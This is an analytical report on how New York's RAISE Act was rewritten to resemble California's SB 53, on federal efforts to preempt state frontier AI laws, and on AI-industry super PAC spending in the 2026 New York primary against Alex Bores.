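Clark's criticisms are more useful because they can be compared with the final law. He thought the bill's key definitions were too broad and 72 hours was too short a deadline for reporting incidents. He also thought large fines could punish minor violations and endanger smaller companies, and that developers might get no chance to correct a problem first. Bores replied that the bill applied only to companies spending over $100 million, and that financial firms already report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The final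 law has narrower definitions and lower fines, but it keeps the 72-hour deadline and gives developers no right to correct violations. The two changes are weak evidence of Anthropic's influence, because copying SB 53 would have produced both regardless of what Clark said.

Tech:NYC, the local industry association, was more moderate than the national groups. By December its president, Julie Samuels, was asking Hochul to match California's law, SB 53. Lapowsky's sources said the association had even preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's.

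Both sides also raised money for Hochul's re-election. Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, reported that Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, an investor who had opposed the bill for months, held fundraisers for her. Bores co-hosted one in October that raised nearly $250,000. Dayen's sources suspected that Hochul had left the bill pending so long to collect from both camps. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations have no impact on government decisions.

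### Hochul's rewrite and the December deal

On 9 December, Hochul sent legislators a proposal to replace the entire text of the RAISE Act with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53. It removed the release ban, the test based on computing cost and the distillation clause. Companies would have 15 days to report incidents, and the maximum penalty would be $1 million even for repeat violations.

One of Lapowsky's sources summed up the governor's message as "take it or leave it", and another saw little difference between signing such a law and vetoing the bill. The large developers already had to follow these rules in California, so a New York copy would have added few duties. It would still have had some value, because New York's Attorney General could have acted against a company that California had left alone.

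Bores and Gounardes had wanted to treat California's law as a minimum. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported that legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of it, and that a veto looked likely if that was Hochul's last offer.

Hochul later defended the changes in the memorandum she issued with her signature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". This was a fair criticism of the release ban, which depended on the phrase "unreasonable risk". Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the Attorney General read the word "reasonable". But Hochul could have addressed that problem by defining the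 term, and her text instead removed the ban. Her objection also doesn't explain the cut in penalties from $10 million to $1 million, since both amounts are specific.

Lobbying partly explains Hochul's proposal. AI companies and start-ups had been urging New York to follow SB 53 more closely, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). One person who had seen the proposal guessed that the super PAC, which began advertising against Bores that week, had frightened Hochul. But her proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked, so that association's requests cannot fully explain it. Hochul probably also liked having a finished text that another Democratic governor had signed and that the largest developers were already preparing to follow.

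The two sides reached a deal on 19 December. The bill was still based on SB 53, but Hochul accepted the 72-hour deadline, higher penalties for repeat violations and a new state office to oversee developers. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) also credits the legislators with stronger wording on safety frameworks. Companies must describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, whereas California requires them to describe how they "approach" risks. The sponsors gave up the release ban and the computing-cost test.

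Hochul may have moved because a veto would have made her, a Democratic governor, appear to be helping President Trump, who had signed an executive order against state AI laws the week before. When she signed, Hochul wrote on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI" but that she did.

Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach and that "we could not get them to see our point of view on that". He said he was happy with the result but would try to fix it later.

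### The final terms

Gounardes introduced the agreed changes in January 2026 as Senate Bill 8828, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026). The bill repeals and replaces the June text. The Assembly passed it on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The June text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after Hochul signed it. It may have been in force for eight days before she signed the replacement, too short a time for the Attorney General to do much to enforce it.

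The table compares the June bill with both states' final laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* (2026) gives the same revenue thresholds and penalties for the two final laws.

| | June 2025 bill | SB 53 | New York's final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the full duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
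| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | No general ban | No general ban |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable only if it causes death or injury | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
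| Third-party audits | None | None | None |
| Whistleblower protection | None | Employees who work on serious safety risks | None |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General and the state's emergency services division | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start date | 90 days after signing | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The 72-hour deadline will apply to developers outside New York too, because the law covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state. A developer that learns of an incident on 1 March will have to report it to New York by 4 March, but would have until 16 March to report it to California. New York's office may then pass the report to other government bodies.

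The final law requires developers to report fewer kinds of incidents than the June bill did, because it copies California's narrower definitions, including the one for stolen model weights. Gounardes's office told the San Francisco Public Press that it wrote the original theft clause to close a loophole. The clause cannot have been a response to the flaw in California's law, though the newspaper presents it as one, because New York's wording dates from March 2025 and California added the condition that narrows its definition only in September.

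The final law requires most reports only after harm has occurred, but it also copies California's clause on models that deceive their developers, which can apply before anyone is hurt. Some press accounts are therefore not quite right in saying that the law requires reports only after harm.

The law requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents but sets penalties only for large ones, as SB 53 appears to do. The final text also drops the Attorney General's explicit power to ask for a court order. Such an order would have been more useful than any fine if a dangerous model were about to go on sale.

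The change from computing cost to revenue helps some developers and burdens others. It exempts companies like Safe Superintelligence from the full duties until their revenue reaches $500 million a year. But as computing gets cheaper, more companies will be able to train models with over 10^26 operations for less than $100 million. The June bill would not have covered those models, but the final law does if the developer's revenue is high enough. California's text also requires some things the June bill did not, such as regular summaries of internal risk assessments.

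New York's most original addition is the office. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The developer must name its major owners in the statement and renew it at least every two years. The office can charge $1,000 for each day a statement is late. The filing requirement resembles a licence, except that the office cannot turn a company down because its models are dangerous.

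### Ceiling or first step?

Trade associations asked Newsom to veto SB 53 in September 2025, but by December AI companies were recommending it to Hochul. Samuels told Route Fifty that if New York adopted a similar framework, "we've just created a national standard". After signing, Hochul said the law created "a unified benchmark" among the leading tech states, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* (2025). In January, Newsom said New York had "adopted our approach".

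These statements support the view that SB 53 became a ceiling. Because of SB 53, a company could tell Hochul that it accepted regulation and wanted only to avoid two sets of rules, which was much easier for a Democratic governor to grant than a veto. SB 53 also put the burden on the RAISE Act's sponsors to justify every difference from California's law.

California's SB 53 plausibly made New York's law weaker, but it may also have made Hochul more likely to sign one. In October, insiders told Transformer that an outright veto was unlikely, especially now that California had acted. Hochul had blocked earlier attempts to restrict AI, so she might have vetoed the RAISE Act if no other large state had gone first.

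After the deal, Bores told Route Fifty that New York had gone beyond SB 53 and proved that the California law was "not the ceiling on AI safety, as some in industry were trying to claim", but "merely a first step". New York's final law does go further in some places, mostly in how fast companies must report and who supervises them. But for 2025, SB 53 is better described as a ceiling, because New York ended up almost exactly where California had on which companies have the full duties, which models they may release and which incidents they must report. New York also left out California's whistleblower protections.

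Bores's view could still prove right, because the new office can write regulations. The law lets it consider additional reporting and publication requirements, such as requiring developers to send it their safety frameworks. It might be able to require reports of stolen model weights before anyone is hurt, which would restore part of what Hochul removed. Companies could object that the legislature deliberately dropped that duty. The office could not use a reporting rule to bring back the release ban.

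## Attempts to override state AI laws from Washington

Congress could have undone the California and New York laws at any point. Under federal preemption, a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject. Companies and legislators in Sacramento and Albany knew this while they bargained.

A developer that expects Congress to override state AI laws has less reason to fight a state bill or to help write a compromise. Suppose a strict bill would cost it $10 million a year and a mild one $2 million. If the law is certain to last, replacing the strict version with the mild one saves the developer $8 million a year. If the developer thinks there is a 75 percent chance that Congress will soon void either version, the expected saving falls to $2 million. A company that expects Congress to do nothing worries instead that several states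 will pass conflicting laws, and it may prefer a single mild law that other states copy.

### The ten-year moratorium

OpenAI asked for federal protection from state laws before the moratorium appeared in Congress. In March 2025, Lehane proposed a voluntary partnership between the federal government and AI companies that would spare the companies "overly burdensome state laws", according to Fortune (2025). States had 741 AI bills pending at the time. Most were unrelated to catastrophic risk, but their number made the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws easy to understand.

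On 22 May 2025, the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace them. Republicans put the ban in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, without the 60 votes most legislation needs. But a budget bill may contain only provisions that affect federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas changed the ban to require states to stop enforcing their AI laws if they wanted federal broadband grants.

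Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium. He suggested that states adopt narrow disclosure rules that would give way once Congress passed a national standard, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The bill Wiener expanded a few weeks later was close to this description. Amodei therefore accepted preemption in principle but objected to blocking state laws without a federal standard to replace them, whereas OpenAI had asked for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation.

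Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitation and about children's safety online. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium with exemptions, but she abandoned the deal a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

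### Who opposed the moratorium

Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had asked Congress to drop the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had also objected. Encode organised five open letters in six weeks, signed by a total of more than 150 organisations and 850 parents, according to a press release from Encode AI (2025). Encode's description of its own role as "instrumental" is self-promotional, but the letters do show that many children's advocates and other groups had joined the opposition.

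The coalition against the moratorium was much broader than the one behind SB 53. The California bill's supporters were mostly AI safety groups, unions and children's organisations. Eight state senators voted against the final text, and no Republican governor campaigned for the bill. The difference in breadth makes sense because opponents of the moratorium did not have to agree on what states should do with their power. Sanders could defend Arkansas's right to pass its own laws without wanting a frontier AI law anywhere.

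Not all 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium objected to preemption. Cruz himself voted to remove it after his deal with Blackburn collapsed. Several of the 99 were still willing to override state AI laws in another bill, though The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* attributes the margin to the popularity of those laws.

### The defence bill and the executive order

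By August 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google were again pressing the White House and Congress to block state AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). At the time, the California Legislature was still considering SB 53, and OpenAI had just asked Newsom for its safe harbour.

Late in the year, Republican leaders tried to add a provision preempting state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. A provision in that bill can become law without winning a vote of its own. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, led the push, but members of the defence committees in both chambers resisted and it failed in early December. Insurance Journal (2025) names Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz as disappointed supporters of a federal standard that would override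 state rules. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, promised to look for another bill to carry the provision.

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December instead. A president cannot void a state law by order, as Wiener pointed out to The New Republic, so the order relied on indirect pressure:

- The Justice Department was to challenge state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.
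- The Commerce Department was to identify onerous state laws, which could cost those states some federal funding.
- Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, were to draft a proposal for Congress.

A draft of Trump's order called SB 53 a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law". Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, by Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, predicted that the Commerce Department would count the New York law as burdensome and said a federal lawsuit against it was likely.

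### Lawsuits and pressure on other states

The Justice Department's first case concerned Colorado, whose AI Act deals with discrimination in decisions such as hiring. xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to stop the state from enforcing the act. Two weeks later, the department joined the case on xAI's side, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days later, the court blocked enforcement (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). By June, Colorado legislators had advanced a narrower replacement.

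Jung counts this as a win for the department, and in practice it was. But Colorado stopped defending the law's enforcement almost immediately, so the case shows little about how a court would rule on a contested challenge to SB 53. The two laws also raise different legal questions, because Colorado's regulates automated decisions about people, while SB 53 regulates disclosure by developers. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026.

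Federal pressure seems to have worked better on legislatures that had not yet acted. Frontier AI bills in Nebraska, Florida and Utah stalled or changed in 2026 after the administration intervened, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. Opponents of a Missouri AI liability bill could point to $900 million in broadband funding that the state might lose. Bills on children's use of chatbots kept advancing because the executive order exempts child safety.

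That exemption was politically useful to the administration. Children's advocates had helped defeat the moratorium, but they had less reason to fight an order that left their own bills alone. This gave frontier laws less protection than they had when preemption threatened every kind of state AI law at once.

Despite Washington's attempts to override state AI laws, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. His office announced the suit in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

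### Federal standards offered in exchange

In 2026, supporters of federal preemption tried to work out what to offer in return. In January, a coalition that included the conservative group Americans for Prosperity asked Congress to suspend certain state laws temporarily while it wrote a national framework (Americans for Prosperity, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*, 2026). The White House published its own proposal in March. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) describes it as comparatively light-touch, with no new AI regulator and a large role for industry-led standards. A speaker on a podcast published by Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) was more critical, describing it as very broad preemption with very little federal policy.

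In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state rules on frontier models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have preserved state laws that apply to everyone and state laws about how people use AI after its release. Even so, a commission of House Democrats said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

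Obernolte and Trahan revised the draft for seven weeks and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the clause on state law is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, SB 315. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but states could still protect children and enforce laws of general application. Whether a case like Bonta's could go ahead would therefore depend on which law the state used.

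In exchange, the bill would create federal duties that go well beyond SB 53.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that must publish a safety framework | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years |
| Third-party audits | None | Every year, plus continuing assessment by a licensed outside body for the very largest developers |
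| Theft of model weights | Reportable only if it causes death or injury | Reportable |
| Maximum civil penalty for most violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict it if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees who work on serious safety risks | No avenue for reporting violations |

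The daily penalty is a large change. A developer that left its safety framework unpublished for 30 days could owe up to $30 million, if the court treated this as one continuing violation. The bill would also require developers to report stolen model weights even if no one has been hurt, a requirement both states had dropped.

The last row of the table relies on Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, which also raises a more serious objection. State laws would lose their force immediately, but the federal system depends on a market of outside assessors that would take years to develop. Until then, developers would have fewer obligations to the states, and few of the new audits would be taking place. The group also objects that the bill's preemption never expires, whereas the June draft's would have lasted three years.

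The gap looks fixable, for instance by delaying preemption until the federal audits begin. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute asked for roughly that in a statement included in *What They're Saying*, a collection from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A permanent clause is harder to defend. An Institute for Law & AI article had argued for dividing authority between the states and the federal government gradually over several years, since nobody yet knows which arrangement will work. Charlie Bullock of the same institute nevertheless called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Calvin of Encode, which had fought the moratorium a year earlier, called the bill a step in the right direction, though he thought important issues remained.

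Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft because its preemption reached too far, but backed the July bill once the clause covered only the risks that the federal rules address, according to *ICYMI* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Groups like this had never been committed to SB 53 specifically. The coalition of 2025 would therefore find it much harder to defeat a bill that overrides only state frontier laws and replaces them with stricter rules.

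The FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Senate negotiators were working on a separate bill. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), their September draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. Wiener had lost his bill in 2024, and Bores and Gounardes part of theirs in 2025, over a broadly similar release ban.

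Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had worked with Blackburn to remove the moratorium. She raised concerns about the Senate talks in September. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected difficulties for what was still the AI safety bill most likely to pass that year. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

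### Where the developers stand

In June 2026, Anthropic set stricter conditions for preemption than it had in 2025. Anthropic (2026) wrote that Congress should not preempt state law unless it passed a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the company's own proposal. It added that preemption should cover only the functions Congress had expressly taken over, and that complying with federal rules should not shield a company from liability under state law. The Washington Legal Foundation article slightly overstates the shift when it presents this as a sign that the private sector was losing enthusiasm for preemption, since Anthropic was setting conditions for preemption rather than rejecting it.

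The FRONTIER Act probably does not meet those conditions. Anthropic wants rules for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold. It also wants penalties that grow with a company's worldwide revenue and protection for employees and contractors who report dangers. Anthropic could still support the bill as a compromise, but by its published standard it should oppose the preemption clause as introduced.

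OpenAI changed its strategy more visibly. A Politico article reposted by Encode AI reported that, with Congress deadlocked, Lehane turned to what he calls "reverse federalism", getting large states to pass matching laws that together amount to a national standard. The company's June 2026 blueprint for Congress would write SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois bill into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July, Lehane (2026) praised Obernolte and Trahan's work as a productive step and said states should not manage major national security risks. Forkast reported that by September OpenAI was also backing further requirements in California.

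OpenAI still wants one national standard, but what it will accept in that standard has changed a great deal. In March 2025 it offered the federal government a voluntary partnership. By July 2026 it was calling for independent audits and mandatory incident reports.

xAI has gone to court against a state law. Google and Meta both favoured preemption in December 2025, but how much federal regulation they would accept in return is less clear. Calvin told The New Republic that Meta was among the companies lobbying "most fervently" to block state rules. He is an opponent, though the claim fits Meta's other activity that year, including its Californian super PAC.

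### Did the threat weaken the state laws?

There is little evidence that the threat of preemption made California and New York settle for weaker laws. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, before the moratorium was proposed, so he did not need pressure from Congress to reject a strict bill. The deepest cuts to SB 53 came in September 2025, two months after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium and before the next serious attempt at preemption. California's own politics explain those cuts better. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that across the states the strictest bills failed and modest ones resembling industry practice became law, as one would expect if companies and governors had enough influence to block strict bills without help from Washington.

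The timing in New York also fits this theory poorly. Hochul proposed copying SB 53 two days before Trump signed his order, although a draft of the order had been circulating since November. She made her concessions to the legislature after he signed it, so the order may well have made the final law stricter.

The rival theory is that defeating the moratorium made the state laws possible, and it fits California better than New York. Wiener added the transparency duties to SB 53 a week after the Senate vote, and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of the bill, said the defeat was a reason for the state to act. But Wiener had been waiting for the working group's report, so he might have expanded the bill in July anyway. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June, after the House had approved the moratorium but before the Senate voted, so legislators were evidently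 willing to pass a law that Congress might soon make unenforceable.

The defeat mattered most for its effect on the state laws. Had the House version passed, neither state could have enforced its law until 2035. Cruz's version might have let California keep SB 53 if it gave up broadband money, but it would also have given governors who were already nervous about the AI industry another reason to veto these bills.

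It also changed what companies could gain by waiting. OpenAI began its campaign for matching state laws after preemption had stalled, as a company would if it no longer expected Congress to override state laws. Lehane told Politico that the strategy had already succeeded in California and New York. He overstated its success, because California had rejected most of what he asked for in 2025 and Hochul had her own reasons for copying California's law. His account fits Illinois better, because OpenAI chose that state as its next target while legislators were still working on the bill.

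## Super PAC spending against Alex Bores and in the 2026 elections

While the AI industry's lobbyists were asking Congress to override state laws, some of its investors and executives were raising money to influence congressional elections. They copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), the method is to build a very large fund, punish candidates who favour rules the industry dislikes, and give money to allies and potential allies in both parties.

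A super PAC's threat to spend can affect many more legislators than the spending itself. A $100 million fund can put $10 million into at most ten races, but every legislator considering an AI bill has to weigh the risk of being one of the ten. For the threat to work, the fund must first make a convincing example of someone.

The method has sometimes failed. Tiffany Muller, who runs the campaign finance group End Citizens United, pointed to the 2026 Senate race in Illinois, where a crypto-backed committee spent $10 million against Juliana Stratton, but she won by almost 100,000 votes. Fairshake also upset some of its own donors. The investor Ron Conway gave it $500,000 but later broke with it angrily over Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, according to Sludge (2025). He then became an early donor to the AI industry's version of Fairshake.

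### Leading the Future and Meta's committee

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025, while the California Legislature was debating SB 53 and the RAISE Act was awaiting Governor Hochul's decision. Its first backers pledged more than $100 million. They were the investor Ron Conway, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. Fortune (2025) quotes the group's promise to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain superiority in AI, and the politicians behind them. The group supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws.

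The network has one arm for Democratic races, Think Big, and one for Republican races, American Mission. Two consultants, one from each party, run the network. Zac Moffatt was a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign, and Josh Vlasto worked for Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, OpenAI's Chris Lehane reportedly recruited them. If that is right, OpenAI was closer to the super PAC than the donor list suggests. The list includes OpenAI's president and investors but not the company itself.

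In April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but at about that time its super PACs had disclosed only $50 million in donations in federal filings. The larger figure may include pledges, or money held by affiliated groups that do not have to name their donors.

In August 2025, Meta confirmed that it was forming its own super PAC, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, and it planned to put tens of millions of dollars into supporting pro-AI candidates, according to Particle News's summary of the reports. A committee for state elections can influence bills like SB 53 more directly than Leading the Future's congressional spending can, because state legislators write those bills. The congressional spending could affect state laws mainly by helping to elect people who would vote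 to override them.

### Public First and the limits on Anthropic's money

A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months after Leading the Future. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded it. Its central organization is a nonprofit, Public First Action, which has ties to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First. The network supports stronger safeguards and opposes preemption unless Congress passes stronger rules than the states have.

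Anthropic (2026) gave the nonprofit $20 million in February, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments made AI policy. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the money to influence federal elections, but neither organization disclosed this until Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Many newspapers incorrectly reported that the gift would pay for election advertising. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* argues that the misunderstanding helped Public First, because politicians and other donors believed it had a very rich company behind it.

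Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic's announcement (2026) describes a wider restriction that bars using either gift to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

Even so, the gifts could affect elections indirectly. Such a nonprofit cannot make campaigning its primary activity, which usually means keeping it below half of total spending. If Public First Action spent Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it could spend almost $40 million of other people's money on elections and stay under that limit. It can also be hard to tell the two activities apart. The group ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and urging people to call him about AI safeguards. The tax authorities might not count the advertisement as political because it did not tell people how to vote.

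Carson has objected to descriptions of his group as an Anthropic tool. He said it had raised $30 million before the company's first gift, and that its donors included employees of OpenAI and Google. The group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so at most a quarter of the total had come from Anthropic.

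The table separates company money from personal money. The figures for Leading the Future come from Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) describes AnthroPAC, a committee that Anthropic set up for its staff.

| Donor | Amount | Recipient | Can it pay for election campaigns? |
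|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $25 million each | Leading the Future | Yes |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Among the largest donors | Leading the Future | Yes |
| Anthropic | $40 million | Public First Action | No, under the company's own restriction |
| Dario Amodei | $1 million | Public First network | Yes |
| Anthropic employees | Up to $5,000 each per year | AnthroPAC | Yes, through donations to candidates |
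| Meta | Tens of millions planned | Its Californian super PAC | Yes |

Reporters often described the 2026 campaign as a war between OpenAI and Anthropic. That describes the people and policies involved fairly well, but not the money, since Brockman and Amodei made personal donations and Brockman's were far larger.

### The campaign against Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores wrote in *The Nation* that he got a call about it on 16 November 2025. The next day, Moffatt and Vlasto publicly accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would handcuff the United States in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025). Three weeks after the call, the group promised to spend at least $10 million against him, according to Bores (2026).

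Hochul had not yet decided what to do with the RAISE Act. The second announcement came at almost the same time as her 9 December proposal to replace its text. The super PAC could therefore have hoped to influence her as well as the voters of New York's 12th district, the wealthy Manhattan seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. But weakening the bill cannot have been its only aim. Leading the Future accepted the amended law, as an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) noted, but kept attacking Bores. By 19 February, two months after Hochul signed, it had spent $1.1 million on the race, and it spent about $7 million more before the June primary.

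Bores said he consulted OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers while drafting the RAISE Act, and that he dropped third-party audits because the industry refused to accept them, according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. This is only his account, but it is one possible explanation for the early cuts to the bill, which the legislature made before Hochul was involved. It also suggests that making concessions to companies during drafting did not protect him from being targeted by their investors.

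Think Big, the Democratic arm of Leading the Future, ran the advertisements and spent nearly $120,000 on the first one in December. The second accused Bores of making hundreds of thousands of dollars in his former job at Palantir by "building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency, and of powering its deportations. Bores says he left the company because of its immigration work, and his campaign sent Think Big a letter calling the claims false and defamatory. The attack was awkward for Leading the Future because Lonsdale, one of its main donors, had co-founded Palantir.

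Democratic voters in Manhattan were far more likely to object to deportations than to a law on AI safety frameworks. The network also avoided the subject of AI elsewhere. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that before the Republican primary in a Texas district, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI. Gober won the nomination. Results like this are weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation, since the advertisements were about other subjects.

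Public First's Democratic arm entered the New York race in February with $450,000 in support of Bores, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). The group and its allies soon overtook Leading the Future in spending. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged about $3.5 million and said his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates".

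Bores's opponents began using the support against him. Vlasto said that Anthropic and its investors were spending millions to send Bores to Congress, and rival candidates repeated the charge in debates. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, told him he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores answered that the contest was between two ideologies, not two companies.

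Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the State Assembly, won the primary on 23 June 2026 with about 39 percent of the vote. Bores came second with about 35 percent, and Schlossberg was a distant third.

### What each side spent

The published totals for this race range from about $21 million to almost $28 million, mainly because they include different groups.

| Source | Against Bores | For Bores | Groups included |
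|---|---|---|---|
| NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* | About $8 million | About $13 million | Leading the Future and Public First networks |
| Sledge | $21.3 million for both sides together | | The same two networks |
| Stan | Over $8.1 million | About $15 million | The same two networks |
| Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* | $8 million | $19 million | Leading the Future, and all super PACs Rogelberg classed as pro-safety |
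| The Verge | $27.83 million for both sides together | | The tech industry |

Sledge's figure is the best one for the two networks because it comes from Federal Election Commission records and matches the rounded numbers in NOTUS. Stan's figure for Public First is about $2 million higher, possibly because it includes an allied group. Rogelberg's wider category probably covers other donors such as Larsen. Sources agree on about $8 million in spending against Bores, so the AI groups supporting him outspent those opposing him by at least 1.6 to 1, and perhaps by more than 2 to 1.

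None of these totals includes the $10 million that a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent in support of Lasher. With that money included, outside groups spent about $18 million helping Lasher or attacking Bores, and between $13 million and $19 million helping Bores. The two men therefore had roughly equal outside help, although AI money made up nearly all of the support for Bores and none of the support for Lasher.

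### What the defeat shows

NOTUS counted Bores's defeat as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. The super PAC had spent $8 million and had attacked Bores for writing the RAISE Act, but the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the act and also wanted a moratorium on building data centres. Carson had said before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way". In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

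Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. Hochul, Bloomberg and Nadler had endorsed him, he had once worked for Nadler, and Rogelberg reports that observers expected him to win. He campaigned mostly on housing, affordability and his long experience in Democratic politics.

The attacks may still have decided the result. The margin was about four percentage points, so Bores would have won if slightly more than 2 percent of voters had switched from Lasher to him. The $8 million in advertising might have moved that many, but so might Bloomberg's $10 million or Nadler's endorsement, and nobody can separate these effects after a single election.

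Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the attacks had helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin is an ally of Bores, who might have become better known during the campaign anyway. Public First's advertisements must also account for part of his rise. But Leading the Future caused much of that spending, since Public First exists to counter it and Larsen said he was responding to threats. Without the attacks, Bores would probably have had far less financial support.

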